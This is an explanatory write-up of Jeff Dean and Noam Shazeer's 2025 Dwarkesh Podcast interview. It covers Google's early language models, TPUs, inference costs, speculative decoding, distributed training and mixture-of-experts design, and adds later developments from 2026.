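# Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer on the Dwarkesh Podcast (February 2025)

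## The interview, the speakers and their 25 years at Google

*Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* is a podcast interview, two and a quarter hours long, that Dwarkesh Patel published on 12 February 2025. Dean was Google's chief scientist. Shazeer was a vice president of engineering there and a co-inventor of the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. They were two of the three technical leads of Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The conversation starts with Google's early years, moves on to how large models work and what they cost to run, and ends with AI systems that help build their successors.

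The interview was recorded about two months before it was published. Dean mentioned that 15,000 people had been at NeurIPS, a large annual AI research conference, "last week", and that Google had released Deep Research, a Gemini feature that searches the web and writes a report, about a week earlier. NeurIPS's *Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the conference dates as 10 to 15 December 2024, and Citron's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (2024) announced Deep Research on 11 December. The recording was therefore most likely made in the week of 16 December 2024. The forecasts should be dated from then, so when Dean called something plausible "in the next year or two years", he meant by the end of 2026.

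A few terms come up throughout. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Training means running the model over a large body of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. In a Transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use any earlier part of a text when it processes a token. A mixture of experts is a model with many separate parts, called experts, only a few of which process any given token.

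### Two careers

Dean joined Google in 1999, when it had 25 or 26 employees. Shazeer came across the company at a job fair that year but didn't apply, because everyone he knew used its search engine and he assumed it was already huge. He sent a résumé on a whim in 2000. He planned to stay a little while, make some money and then do AI research on his own for as long as he liked. Google gave every new employee a mentor, and his was Dean.

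Shazeer has since left and come back twice, returning in 2012 and 2024. exchange4media's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join OpenAI* (2026) dates the second absence from 2021 to August 2024. He spent it running Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, and Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to get him and a team of his researchers back, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026).

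Dean's interest in neural networks is older than Google. For his undergraduate thesis in 1990, he worked out two ways to split the training of a network across a 32-processor computer. Training relies on backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how each parameter should change. In Dean's first method, now called data parallelism, every processor held a full copy of the network and handled its own share of the examples. In the second, now called model parallelism, each processor held a different part of the network and the examples passed from one to the next. Large training runs still use both methods.

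Dean thought 32 processors would be enough to train "really awesome neural nets". He later estimated that he had needed about a million times as much computing power, which became available only around 2008 to 2010. He credits Moore's law, the steady improvement in chips, but a doubling every 18 months for 20 years gives a factor of only about 10,000. The other factor of 100 had to come from using many more processors at once.

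In 2001, Shazeer built his first language model, a spelling corrector for search queries that ran in the memory of a single machine. Dean remembers testing it with badly misspelled queries like "scrumbled uggs Bundict", which it corrected every time.

### The 2007 language model

Something closer in scale to a modern language model came out of Google's translation research. Franz Och, who led that work, had given up on writing grammar rules and let software learn from examples instead. For a foreign sentence *f*, his kind of system searches for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

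P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

The first factor, the language model, measures how likely the candidate is as English. It can be built from any English text, so it could grow enormously. The second factor measures how well the candidate matches the foreign sentence, and estimating it requires texts that people have already translated.

Och's team entered a yearly contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The entrants got 500 sentences on Monday and had to return translations by Friday. Google won by a wide margin, and Dean asked Och when the system would launch. Och told him it was impractical, because it took 12 hours to translate one sentence. (That was already progress. Och recalled in Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that before Google hired him in 2004, his few university machines needed a few days.)

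The language model was in essence a giant table of counts. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the team counted runs of up to five words in 2 trillion words of text. Dean's example was "I really like this restaurant", which might occur 17 times on the web. To get the probability of the last word given the four before it, divide:

P(restaurant | I really like this) = count(I really like this restaurant) / count(I really like this)

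If the four-word run occurred 1,000 times (a made-up number), the probability would be 1.7%. Most possible five-word runs never occur, even in 2 trillion words, so a plain count would give them a probability of zero. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), describes a way to handle these cases by looking up a run one word shorter and multiplying by a penalty. The results are no longer true probabilities, but they take little computation, even on a very large scale. The inventors named the method Stupid Backoff.

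Dean found that the contest system read from disk 100,000 separate times for every word it translated. He spent two or three months with the team compressing the table until it fitted in the memory of 200 machines, and he made the translation program send its lookups in large groups that the machines could process in parallel. By his account, the time per sentence fell from 12 hours to about 100 milliseconds, which is a speed-up of about 430,000 times.

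Dean's recollection holds up very well on scale but less well on timings. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007), which lists Dean as fifth author, reported training on up to 2 trillion tokens and storing up to 300 billion n-grams. Citing that paper, *Language Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition Meets the Web* (Chelba, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2011) put the number of lookups at about 100,000 per sentence, whereas Dean remembered that many per word. Chelba and colleagues calculated that, at 7 milliseconds per trip across the network, doing the lookups one at a time takes 700 seconds. Sending them in 25 batches of 4,000 takes less than a second, because the program waits for only 25 trips.

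Twenty-five trips at 7 milliseconds each take 0.175 seconds, so Dean's figure of 100 milliseconds is about the right size. He gave the 12-hour figure from memory, but it isn't implausible. A disk read of that kind takes roughly 10 milliseconds, so 100,000 reads per word would take about 17 minutes a word, or about 12 hours for a 43-word sentence.

Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that the 2007 system was a large language model in an important sense, because its 2 trillion training tokens are comparable to the training data of modern ones. They also describe a 2005 talk in which Och showed a bar chart of translation quality rising by a similar amount each time the training text doubled. The audience was visibly shaken, and nearly two decades later researchers outside the big companies reacted to ChatGPT in much the same way.

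Patel asked whether the builders had seen any of this coming. "Not really," Shazeer said. He never thought n-gram models would become artificial intelligence, understandably, since a five-word table can't account for the sixth word back. Early neural networks that did the same job won him over. He thought predicting the next word was "the best problem in the world" because it takes one line to state, the web supplies nearly unlimited examples, and a system that did it perfectly could do almost anything.

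### Cats, chips and the Transformer

The neural networks first had to get bigger. Around 2012 Dean and the Google Brain team, the company's deep learning group, used 16,000 processor cores to train a network on 10 million frames from randomly chosen YouTube videos. The network was trained to compress each unlabeled frame into a more abstract description and then rebuild the frame from it. Eventually one neuron at the top level responded strongly to cats' faces and to little else. Others responded to human faces or to pedestrians seen from behind. Dean estimates that the network was about 50 times bigger than any before it, and he took the result as a sign to keep scaling up. Shazeer rejoined Google that year, after he sat down next to the Brain team at lunch while visiting his wife.

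All of this ran on ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to neural networks. Shazeer explains that on modern chips, arithmetic uses far fewer resources than moving data, so the most efficient computations do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch. Matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in a neural network, is one of them. Two N-by-N matrices contain 2N² numbers, and their product contains another N². Each entry in the product takes N multiplications, so the full product takes N³. For N = 1,000, that is a billion multiplications for three million numbers moved, or over 300 per number, and the ratio increases as the matrices get larger.

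Arithmetic units take up little of the area of a general-purpose chip. Shazeer summed up the opportunity: "Fill the thing up with arithmetic units!" Google did so with the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, its own chip for neural network arithmetic. Using fewer bits for each number makes the multipliers smaller, so more of them fit on the chip. For the first TPU, which was for inference only, the designers settled on eight-bit integers, which can take just 256 different values. Dean admits they weren't sure that models would still work at that precision, but they had some early evidence and built the whole chip around eight-bit arithmetic.

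The bet on low precision succeeded. By the time of the interview, engineers were running models with four-bit numbers (16 values), and some had gone down to two bits or even one. Shazeer added that neither algorithm designers nor chip designers would have got there alone. He said the algorithm designers would call low precision irritating and risky, while the chip designers would ask the algorithm designers what to build. Somebody has to look at both the algorithms and the chips to notice that the model could run three times faster.

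Patel asked what AI would look like if memory had become cheap and arithmetic had stayed expensive. "You'd have a lot more lookups into very large memories," Dean said. The 2007 translation system worked much like this.

The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, relies heavily on arithmetic. During training it can process all the tokens of a text at once, as large matrix multiplications, whereas the networks that had dominated language work before it processed them one at a time. Patel introduced Shazeer as "the single person most responsible for the current AI revolution". That is generous if it rests on the Transformer alone, since *Attention Is All You Need* has eight authors. When Patel asked whether such a discovery was inevitable, Shazeer said it felt as if the idea was "in the air". He pointed to other work on attention and to the neural Turing machine, an earlier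 network with a memory it could read and write, but said some group still had to do it. Patel's description is easier to defend if it also takes into account Shazeer's other work, including the mixture of experts.

### The chatbot Google kept to itself

Google had all this early, but OpenAI's ChatGPT got to the public first. Dean said Google employees could use a chatbot called Meena before ChatGPT came out, and many of them chatted with it over lunch while stuck at home during the pandemic. Google held it back partly because it sometimes said offensive things and partly because it made things up. Dean explained that people at a search company want the right answer 100% of the time, and Meena was nowhere near that. They failed to appreciate how useful a chatbot could be for things nobody would ask a search engine, like drafting a note to the vet or summarising a text.

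Dean said that "maybe" Google would have liked to release it sooner, but he thought the path had been "not a bad" one. He was an executive explaining his own company's delay, and he didn't mention any worry about what a chatbot might do to the search business. No one mentioned that Shazeer had left Google in 2021 and gone on to run a chatbot company.

Patel also asked whether Google regretted publishing the Transformer, given how much money other companies had made from it. Shazeer didn't think so. He said that Google probably needed to see what others did with the idea to grasp how big it was, and that AI is not a fixed pie. But he added that "these days we do publish a little less of what we're doing." Dean described a sliding scale. Google might never publish the techniques it considers most critical. It puts others into a product first and publishes a paper later, as it did with night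 photography on its Pixel phones, or describes them briefly without every detail. It publishes the rest openly.

Neither man said how much less "a little less" was. Google still lets anyone download the parameters of its Gemma family of models. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, counted more than 900 million Gemma downloads in the staff messages that he and Hassabis published in August 2026 as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. But those parameters are a finished product, whereas competitors could learn from the 2017 paper how to build their own models.

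### Where they are now

Shazeer now works for one of those competitors, OpenAI. He announced the move on 17 June 2026, Reuters reported, and Chang (2026) wrote in *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* that he would work there on methods for building models.

Seven weeks later, on 5 August, Pichai told staff that Dean was leaving after 27 years to start a public benefit corporation with Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer, and that Google would be a founding investor. The third Gemini lead, Oriol Vinyals, left the same day to join them at the new company, Discovery Loop, according to *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (Constantin, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over Gemini's development.

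## What it costs to run a model, and why more thinking is affordable

Dean and Shazeer both expected the next big gains to come from inference, by having a trained model do more work on each request. Shazeer gave Patel the economic case as a sum. Even a giant language model does about a trillion operations per token, he said, which was more than most models did at the time, and an operation costs something like 10⁻¹⁸ dollars. The cost of a token is then

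10¹² × $10⁻¹⁸ = $10⁻⁶

and a dollar buys a million of them. A paperback is a cheap pastime, but it gives its reader only about 10,000 tokens per dollar, so the model is 100 times cheaper. Shazeer put a customer support agent at 10,000 times the model's cost, and a software engineer, doctor or lawyer at a million times or more.

That leaves a lot of room to make models more expensive and smarter. Suppose a model writes 1,000 hidden tokens of working for every token it shows:

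| | Tokens per dollar | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1,000,000 | $0.000001 |
| Paperback | 10,000 | $0.0001 |
| Language model with 1,000 hidden tokens per visible one | 1,000 | $0.001 |
| Support agent | 100 | $0.01 |
| Software engineer | 1 | $1 |

With 1,000 hidden tokens for each visible one, the model costs ten times as much as the paperback but a thousandth as much as the engineer. That ratio is pessimistic. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a 2026 podcast interview, Dean imagined a coding model that uses 9,000 tokens of reasoning to write 1,000 tokens of code. At that ratio of nine to one, the model costs a tenth as much as the paperback.

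The ratios for people are rough but reasonable. At a cent a token, a support agent who speaks 100 tokens a minute costs $60 an hour, which is high but plausible. At a dollar a token, an engineer paid $100 an hour produces 100 tokens an hour, or perhaps ten lines of finished code. The comparison assumes that the model's tokens are as good as the engineer's. If the model takes ten attempts to get something right, the cost rises tenfold, and someone may still have to check the result.

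Shazeer's price per operation also assumes a chip that is always busy. At his rate, a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second costs a tenth of a cent per second, or $3.60 an hour, which was about the rent for a top AI chip at the time. The rent stays the same when too few requests come in to keep the chip busy, so if it averages a tenth of its full speed, a dollar buys only 100,000 tokens. The calculation also leaves out the cost of moving data in and out of memory, which can far exceed the cost of the arithmetic when a model serves one user at a time.

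The price customers pay also has to cover training, salaries and profit. Shazeer's figure amounts to $1 per million tokens, and a provider could charge up to $100 per million before its tokens cost more than those in a paperback. At least one heavily used product has become cheaper to run. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, told investors that the cost of a response in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of Google Search, had fallen to its lowest level since launch, though he gave no figure.

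### More compute, better answers

Dean described inference-time compute, the computation spent on answering one request, as a dial that can be turned up to get better answers at a higher cost. The extra cost is worth it for an important problem but not for adding one plus one, where he thought the system should use a calculator.

Patel asked whether they already knew how to use 100 or 1,000 times the compute and get correspondingly better results. "We're working out the algorithms as we speak," Shazeer said. Dean said that ten times the compute gave better answers in Google's own experiments, but he wanted a bigger improvement than they were getting.

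Dean thought search had to be part of the solution. He cited the computer scientist Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that learning and search are the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. Here, search means the model tries several approaches to a problem, drops the ones that fail and puts more work into the ones that look promising.

A simple version shows why the returns shrink. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

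1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If *p* is 10%, making ten attempts raises the chance of at least one success from 10% to 65%. Going to 100 attempts can add at most the remaining 35 points. The actual gain is usually smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and so its attempts aren't independent. Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the correct one, and no check for a business plan is as reliable as running a program against its tests.

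Dean was still recommending this kind of search in a 2026 interview at the start-up investor Y Combinator that 张 wrote up in *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平，推理硬件是下一个关键战场*. AI agents often go off track after 30 or 40 steps. One of his remedies was to have several agents look for routes to the solution while another model judges them and discards the bad ones.

Dean's best example of progress since the Patel interview comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In 2024 Google used specialised systems and translated the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. In 2025 it used a single general Gemini model, which Dean described to Latent Space as roughly the production model "with a little bit more inference budget", and solved five of the six problems, up from four. But the underlying model had also changed, and Dean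 didn't say how much "a little bit" was, so the result doesn't show how much ten times the compute improves results. He did say that people would use Deep Think, Gemini's slowest and most thorough mode, all the time if not for the cost and the wait.

### One token at a time

Part of that cost arises because a Transformer generates text one token at a time. In training, the model processes all the tokens of a text at once, so the chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. In inference, the model can't start on a token until it has the previous one, so for a single user the chip has to fetch every parameter it needs again for each token.

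Dean gave Latent Space rough figures for the waste. A multiplication takes about one picojoule (a trillionth of a joule), or less. Moving a parameter to the multiplier from the far side of the same chip can take 1,000. The remedy is a batch, a group of requests that the chip processes together, so that each parameter it moves serves all of them. With *B* requests in the batch, the energy per multiplication is about

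1 + 1,000/B picojoules

Processing requests in batches of 256 cuts the energy per multiplication from 1,001 picojoules for a single request to about 5. Shazeer's figure of a million tokens per dollar therefore depends on large batches.

But large batches make each user wait longer, and Dean said he would ideally use a batch of one. How much the wait matters depends on the task. He told Patel that Deep Research took a minute or two to write its report, and nobody expected it in one second. Google can hold such work until it has a full batch.

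Speculative decoding gives a single user some of the benefit of a batch. A small, fast model, which Dean called a drafter, predicts the next few tokens, and the big model then checks them in parallel. It can do this because the tokens are already there, as they are in training.

Suppose the text so far is "Thank you for your" and the drafter proposes four more tokens, "help with this project". The big model processes all four in one pass and computes its own choice for each position. Its first three choices match the draft, but its fourth is "matter", so the system keeps "help with this" and replaces "project" with "matter". The text is now four tokens longer, and the chip has fetched the big model's parameters only once.

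If the big model had rejected "help", the system would also have thrown away the other three, because the drafter chose them to follow "help". A bad drafter therefore wastes time but doesn't make the answer worse. When the big model always picks its most likely token, the final text is the same as it would have written alone.

By 2026 Dean was talking about drafts of eight tokens, of which the big model accepts five or six. The chip then produces about five times as many tokens each time it fetches the parameters. The big model does some arithmetic on tokens it rejects, but arithmetic uses fewer resources than fetching the parameters.

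### The price of a long memory

Batches help much less with long inputs, because users share the model's parameters but not each other's documents. At the time of the interview, the context window, the input that a model can attend to directly while it answers, could hold up to a few million tokens. Dean said that was hundreds of pages of PDF, 50 research papers or hours of video. He wanted trillions of tokens, so that a model could attend to the entire internet or, with permission, to all of a person's emails, documents and photos.

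The naive form of attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for *n* tokens. Going from a million tokens to a trillion makes the text a million times longer, and the number of comparisons grows by

(10⁶)² = 10¹²

Dean said that millions of tokens barely worked "on a fair bit of hardware", so doing a trillion times the work is not feasible.

Memory is a problem too. For each token in the context, the model stores a set of numbers at every layer to use when processing later tokens. Shazeer estimated that these take between a kilobyte and a megabyte per token, and Dean suggested 10 kilobytes. At Dean's figure, a million tokens take up 10 gigabytes and a trillion 10 petabytes.

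Parameters are far more compact. Shazeer guessed that a model can memorise about one fact per parameter. That is probably an overestimate, because many models use eight bits or fewer per parameter, and even a date of birth within the last century takes about 15 bits to store, since it has about 36,500 possible values. But even if a fact takes ten parameters, that is only about 10 bytes.

Dean's reason for not just training the model on everything was that training mixes tens of trillions of tokens into far fewer parameters, and the result is "a bit squishy". The model may get a date wrong when it relies on its training, but it has the exact text of a document in its context.

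In 2026 Dean still told Latent Space that a million tokens was about as far as the existing method could go. He proposed giving users "the illusion" of attending to trillions of tokens, using a process much like a search engine's. Many small models working in parallel would first pick out perhaps 30,000 documents, totaling about 30 million tokens. A better model would narrow these down to 117, and the most capable model would read only those. At the same average length, 117 documents come to about 117,000 tokens, which fit easily into a context window of a million. But if the weaker models wrongly discarded a document, the best model would never receive it.

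### How much computing the world will want

Google built its first TPU after Dean worked out that three minutes of speech recognition per user per day would double the company's server fleet. Patel asked for the same kind of estimate for 2030. Dean gave three factors:

- More thinking could make each request 50 to 1,000 times as expensive.
- Only 10% or 20% of computer users had discovered chatbots, and as the rest joined and everyone used them more heavily, demand would grow by another 10 to 100 times.
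- The models would probably be bigger, for another 10 to 100 times.

The low ends multiply to 5,000 and the high ends to 10 million. Dean stressed that inference hardware therefore had to become extremely efficient. Money alone couldn't meet such demand. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $31 billion on capital projects in 2022, according to Fortune (2026). Five thousand times that is $155 trillion a year, more than the output of the world economy (about $110 trillion).

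Shazeer answered that the economy would grow. He started from the share of world GDP that people would choose to spend on AI, and imagined a personal assistant that sees what its owner sees and gains 5 or 10 IQ points each time the owner doubles the spending. He asked whether you would rather pay $10 a day, or $20 a day for a smarter assistant. Eight billion people paying $10 a day would spend $29 trillion a year, about a quarter of today's world GDP. But Shazeer thought world GDP was "almost certainly" going to rise by two orders of magnitude because of all the artificial engineers. He expected millions to billions of robots to build data centres, and said that "probably we'll have solved unlimited energy and carbon issues by that point".

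If "that point" is 2030, as Patel's question implied, this is an extraordinary forecast. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, and at that rate it takes about 156 years to grow a hundredfold. Growing that much in the six years from the end of 2024 would mean more than doubling every year. Nothing like that happened in 2025 or 2026, so the economy would now have to more than triple every year through 2030. Automated engineers would also have to wait for things like power stations and factories to be built, until robots could build them much faster than people do. Shazeer gave no argument that robots could do this by 2030.

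Dean found this an interesting thought experiment but wasn't sure he completely agreed. He said that getting even partway there would take a lot of computing. His own estimate depends only on computing getting cheaper and people continuing to find uses for it, not on an explosion in GDP.

So far, usage is growing about as fast as Dean expected. Fortune reported that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, up 6.7-fold from 480 trillion a year earlier. Token counts don't reflect the size of the models, so this growth should be compared only with Dean's other two factors, which multiply to between 500 and 100,000. Over six years, that works out to growth of 2.8 to 6.8 times a year, and Google's growth is near the top of that range.

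The number of tokens that customers process through Google's API, which connects their software to Google's models, has grown more slowly. The figure for the third quarter of 2025 is from TipRanks, and those for the first half of 2026 are from Pichai. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) gives the latest figure, and *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives the spending figures.

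| Quarter | API tokens per minute | Alphabet's capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | $35.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | $51.4 billion |

API traffic grew about 4.6-fold in a year, while spending roughly doubled. Cheaper tokens probably explain part of the difference, though the spending also pays for training and for computing power that Google rents out.

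Patel asked whether Google's plans for data centres were aggressive enough. Dean wouldn't comment on future spending, because "our CEO and CFO would prefer I probably not". Alphabet has since raised its 2026 spending forecast to as much as $205 billion, according to The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026). Pichai said in July that Google still couldn't supply as much computing as customers wanted, so the 2024 plans don't look too aggressive, judging by demand.

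But they strain the company's finances. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more cash than it took in, its first such shortfall in at least a decade. The gap widened to $9.1 billion in the third quarter, Rijo reported, and the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Tokens can be very cheap to buy even when the machines that produce them use up more cash than one of the world's most profitable companies earns.

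### Chips for inference

Dean told Patel that heavy use of inference might justify more specialised hardware. Google's first TPU only ran inference and the ones that followed also handled training, but Google has since moved back towards specialisation. In 2025 it introduced Ironwood as a TPU designed mainly for inference, and the next generation includes the 8t for training and the 8i for inference.

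By 2026 Dean wanted to go further. 张 reported that in the Y Combinator interview Dean called specialised hardware an important way to save energy and cut waiting times. He considered it more effective than general-purpose AI chips, among which he included TPUs. He suggested moving data as little as possible and building very low precision into the hardware, without circuits for precisions the model doesn't need. He asked the audience to imagine what they could build if models responded 50 times faster.

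But a specialised chip may suit a model that nobody uses any more. Dean told Latent Space that a new design can take two years to reach a data centre and must then stay useful for another three to five, so its designers have to guess what AI researchers will want to run two to six years ahead. Google sometimes hedges by giving a speculative feature a small part of the chip. The feature may make some computations ten times faster, and little chip area is wasted if researchers turn out not to need it.

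## How Gemini is built, and the modular model Dean wants

The ideas that work in testing will determine what AI researchers want to run in a few years. At Google, researchers first test an idea at small scale. Shazeer told Patel that his dream was to wake up with an idea, code it that day and have the first results by evening. He thought this was very achievable, as long as researchers had a simple code base to copy and alter. Dean said a trial like that might take an hour or two. Most ideas go no further, because they don't look promising next to the baseline. Researchers test the rest one at a time at larger scale, then combine the successful ones to see whether they still work together.

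Patel asked how often improvements fail to work together. "It happens 50% of the time," Shazeer said. Dean gave the example of a better way of handling video that interacts badly with a new way of updating the parameters. Nobody can check for every clash in advance, since 20 improvements make 190 pairs and large tests are expensive. Complexity is also a reason to leave out some changes that do work. Shazeer said it makes everything slower and riskier, but every researcher wants his own invention in the final model.

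Shazeer called the largest runs "N = 1 experiments". Google trains the full model once, with all the changes in it, so it can't compare the result with a run that leaves out a particular change. He said that to find out why something isn't working, you put a bunch of brilliant people in a room and have them stare at it.

Bugs are hard to notice in such a run because neural networks tolerate so much noise that a mistake rarely makes them fail outright. Shazeer said that most bugs do nothing, some make the model slightly worse, and some make it better, in which case the team has discovered something. A slightly worse model could come from bad data or from numbers with too few bits. Dean joked that the cause could also be one faulty machine, "MUQQ17", setting the same bit in all the gradients (the numbers used to determine how to change each parameter).

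Google expected silent data corruption from faulty machines to affect training every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware faults, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall. But repeating a step can't expose a bug in the code, because the bug produces the same result both times.

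### Training in several cities at once

Google trains its largest models in several metropolitan areas at once. It uses data parallelism, as in Dean's thesis, with a full copy of the model at each site. At the end of every step the sites pool their gradients, so all the copies get the same update. Dean said a 50-millisecond delay between sites doesn't matter much, because one step of a large model usually takes at least a few seconds, and the delay would add only 1% to a five-second step.

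Bandwidth matters far more. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the gradient for each takes two bytes. Every step, a site has to send

100 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

With five-second steps, that is 40 gigabytes a second, or as much as 3,200 home internet connections of 100 megabits a second can carry.

This kind of training is synchronous, so no copy starts the next step until all of them have finished the last one. The Google Brain team's early system was asynchronous. Each copy sent its gradients to a central machine when it was ready and carried on, so it was often working from slightly outdated parameters. Dean admitted that this makes the parameters "wiggle around a bit" and makes people uneasy about the theory, but he said it works in practice and lets you scale much further. Shazeer was much happier with synchronous training, because his asynchronous results used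 to depend on whether a web crawler was running on the same machine, and he couldn't repeat them.

Dean suggested recording when each update happened and on which data, so that researchers could replay a run exactly. Shazeer answered that this would help with debugging but wouldn't let him compare two runs. If he changed one setting, the second run would also have a different pattern of slow machines.

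Google has since built something very close to Dean's log. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which lists Dean as an adviser, describes a system that divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model. At every step, a learner sends about one twenty-fourth of its parameters to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived without waiting for slower learners. The program also keeps an "event tape" that can be replayed to reproduce the run bit for bit.

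The team can also write artificial tapes, with failures at chosen moments. Two runs with different settings could follow the same tape, which would also deal with Shazeer's objection. But a replay has to wait for the particular learners on the tape, so it loses the main advantage of asynchrony.

The approach does best when hardware fails often. The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% in a synchronous system that carries on with fewer chips after a failure. The two systems produced five-billion-parameter models that were about equally good, averaging 69.8 and 69.7 on text benchmarks.

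*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) puts the synchronous figure at only 27%, but for a system that can't keep running with fewer chips. Gemini 2.5's system could, so 58% is the fairer comparison. The paper also reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. By the arithmetic above, synchronous training of a model that size needs about 38 gigabits a second.

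Those are small models by Google's standards, and Douillard doesn't say that Gemini uses the method. Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously, on multiple 8,960-TPU pods in several data centres. Dean had expected "a bit more asynchrony" as training runs grew, and this work makes his expectation more plausible.

### Why every expert stays in memory

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 are both mixture-of-experts models. Shazeer, Dean, Geoffrey Hinton and four co-authors introduced the modern form in 2017, in "Outrageously Large Neural Networks". The idea goes back to at least 1991, when Hinton published "Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts" with Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Steven Nowlan.

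Each layer of an ordinary Transformer has an attention step and then a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that one network with many and adds a router, which gives each expert a probability for the token. Only the experts with the highest probabilities run. If the router picks expert 7 with probability 0.5 and expert 40 with probability 0.3, the output for token *x* is

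y = 0.5 × E₇(x) + 0.3 × E₄₀(x)

The model can therefore have a vast number of parameters and still do little arithmetic per token.

A router may send most tokens to a few favourites, so training includes a penalty for uneven use. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give a common version:

penalty = n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here *n* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability the router gives it. With 64 experts and one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if each expert gets an equal share and 64 if one expert gets every token.

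Shazeer corrected a common mistake about the benefits. People assume that if a token doesn't need an expert, the chip doesn't have to fetch that expert's parameters from memory. That would be true for a single token, but a busy service processes tokens in large batches. Suppose a batch has 1,024 tokens, and the router sends each one to two of 64 experts. On average an expert gets

1,024 × 2 / 64 = 32 tokens

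If the router chose at random, the chance that a given expert got no tokens would be less than one in 100 trillion. The chip therefore uses every expert for every batch, so the whole model has to sit in fast memory, even though a mixture of experts reduces the amount of arithmetic.

It also needs bigger batches. Shazeer said modern chips are efficient only if they do hundreds of operations for each piece of data they fetch, so 32 tokens per expert is too few. Giving each expert 256 tokens requires a batch of 8,192. That favours companies like Google, which have a lot of traffic and many closely connected chips.

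### A model that many teams could extend

Dean thought current mixture-of-experts models were too regular, because all the experts are the same size and the paths through them merge again almost immediately. He wanted "a more organic structure", partly inspired by the specialised areas of the brain. Some experts would take 100 or 1,000 times as much computation as others, and some paths would run through many layers while others used only one. Google could keep several copies of a popular maths expert and move an expert on Tahitian dance to slower, cheaper memory. Connections would be dense within a chip and sparser between chips, and only the most important information would travel between cities.

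Before a big training run, Google has to settle on a single mix of data, and more text in other languages may mean less code. Dean would rather have 100 teams around Google each train a separate module, such as one for Southeast Asian languages or one for the programming language Haskell, and plug it into a larger model. This would be a form of continual learning, because the model would improve piece by piece without being retrained from scratch.

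Modules could also keep data separate. Google's staff could have a module trained on internal documents and closed to everyone else, and one trained on restricted YouTube data could run only inside YouTube. Shazeer liked the idea of a module with all his private data.

To stop the model growing forever, Dean would use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. Ordinary training gives the small model only the word that actually came next, while distillation gives it the large model's probabilities for all the likely next words, which contain much more information. Dean would distil each module into a smaller version, delete the big one, add new capacity and train that on whatever the small version didn't know. This could happen in a thousand places at once. Google could also distil the whole model into a compact one for a particular task, once a day or even once an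 hour.

Distillation began with something like separate modules. Dean told Latent Space that his team had trained about 50 specialist models on different parts of a collection of 300 million images, such as mammals or indoor scenes. Together they did much better than one general model but were impractical to run, so the team distilled them into one. Google now distils Gemini's smaller models, those of Flash size and below, from larger ones. To save storage, it keeps the larger model's probabilities for only a limited number of possible next tokens. Dean said that for several generations the new Flash had been at least as good as the previous Pro.

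Shazeer complained that distillation was too slow. He wanted a way to instantly turn a giant model into one that fits on a phone. Dean thought training in general should get more out of each token. Shazeer estimated that a person has seen a billion tokens, and a model trains on at least 10,000 times as many. Dean suggested, for example, going through the world's text 100 times while randomly switching off parts of the network, so that it can't simply memorise the text. This would take a lot of computation, but it was one reason he didn't believe AI companies were about to run out of data.

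Shazeer's main objection to the modular plan was scientific. He said that while the field is moving fast, it is often best to train from scratch, because researchers can compare complete runs and learn what to build next. Dean replied that they could change one module, freeze the rest of the model and compare the two versions. Shazeer was quickly persuaded, saying that research could become cheaper and faster if improving a module costs much less than training a whole model.

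Dean's answer works for a module that does a self-contained job, but less well for a change that affects every module at once, such as a change to attention. The 50% failure rate also suggests that modules that do well on their own may not work together.

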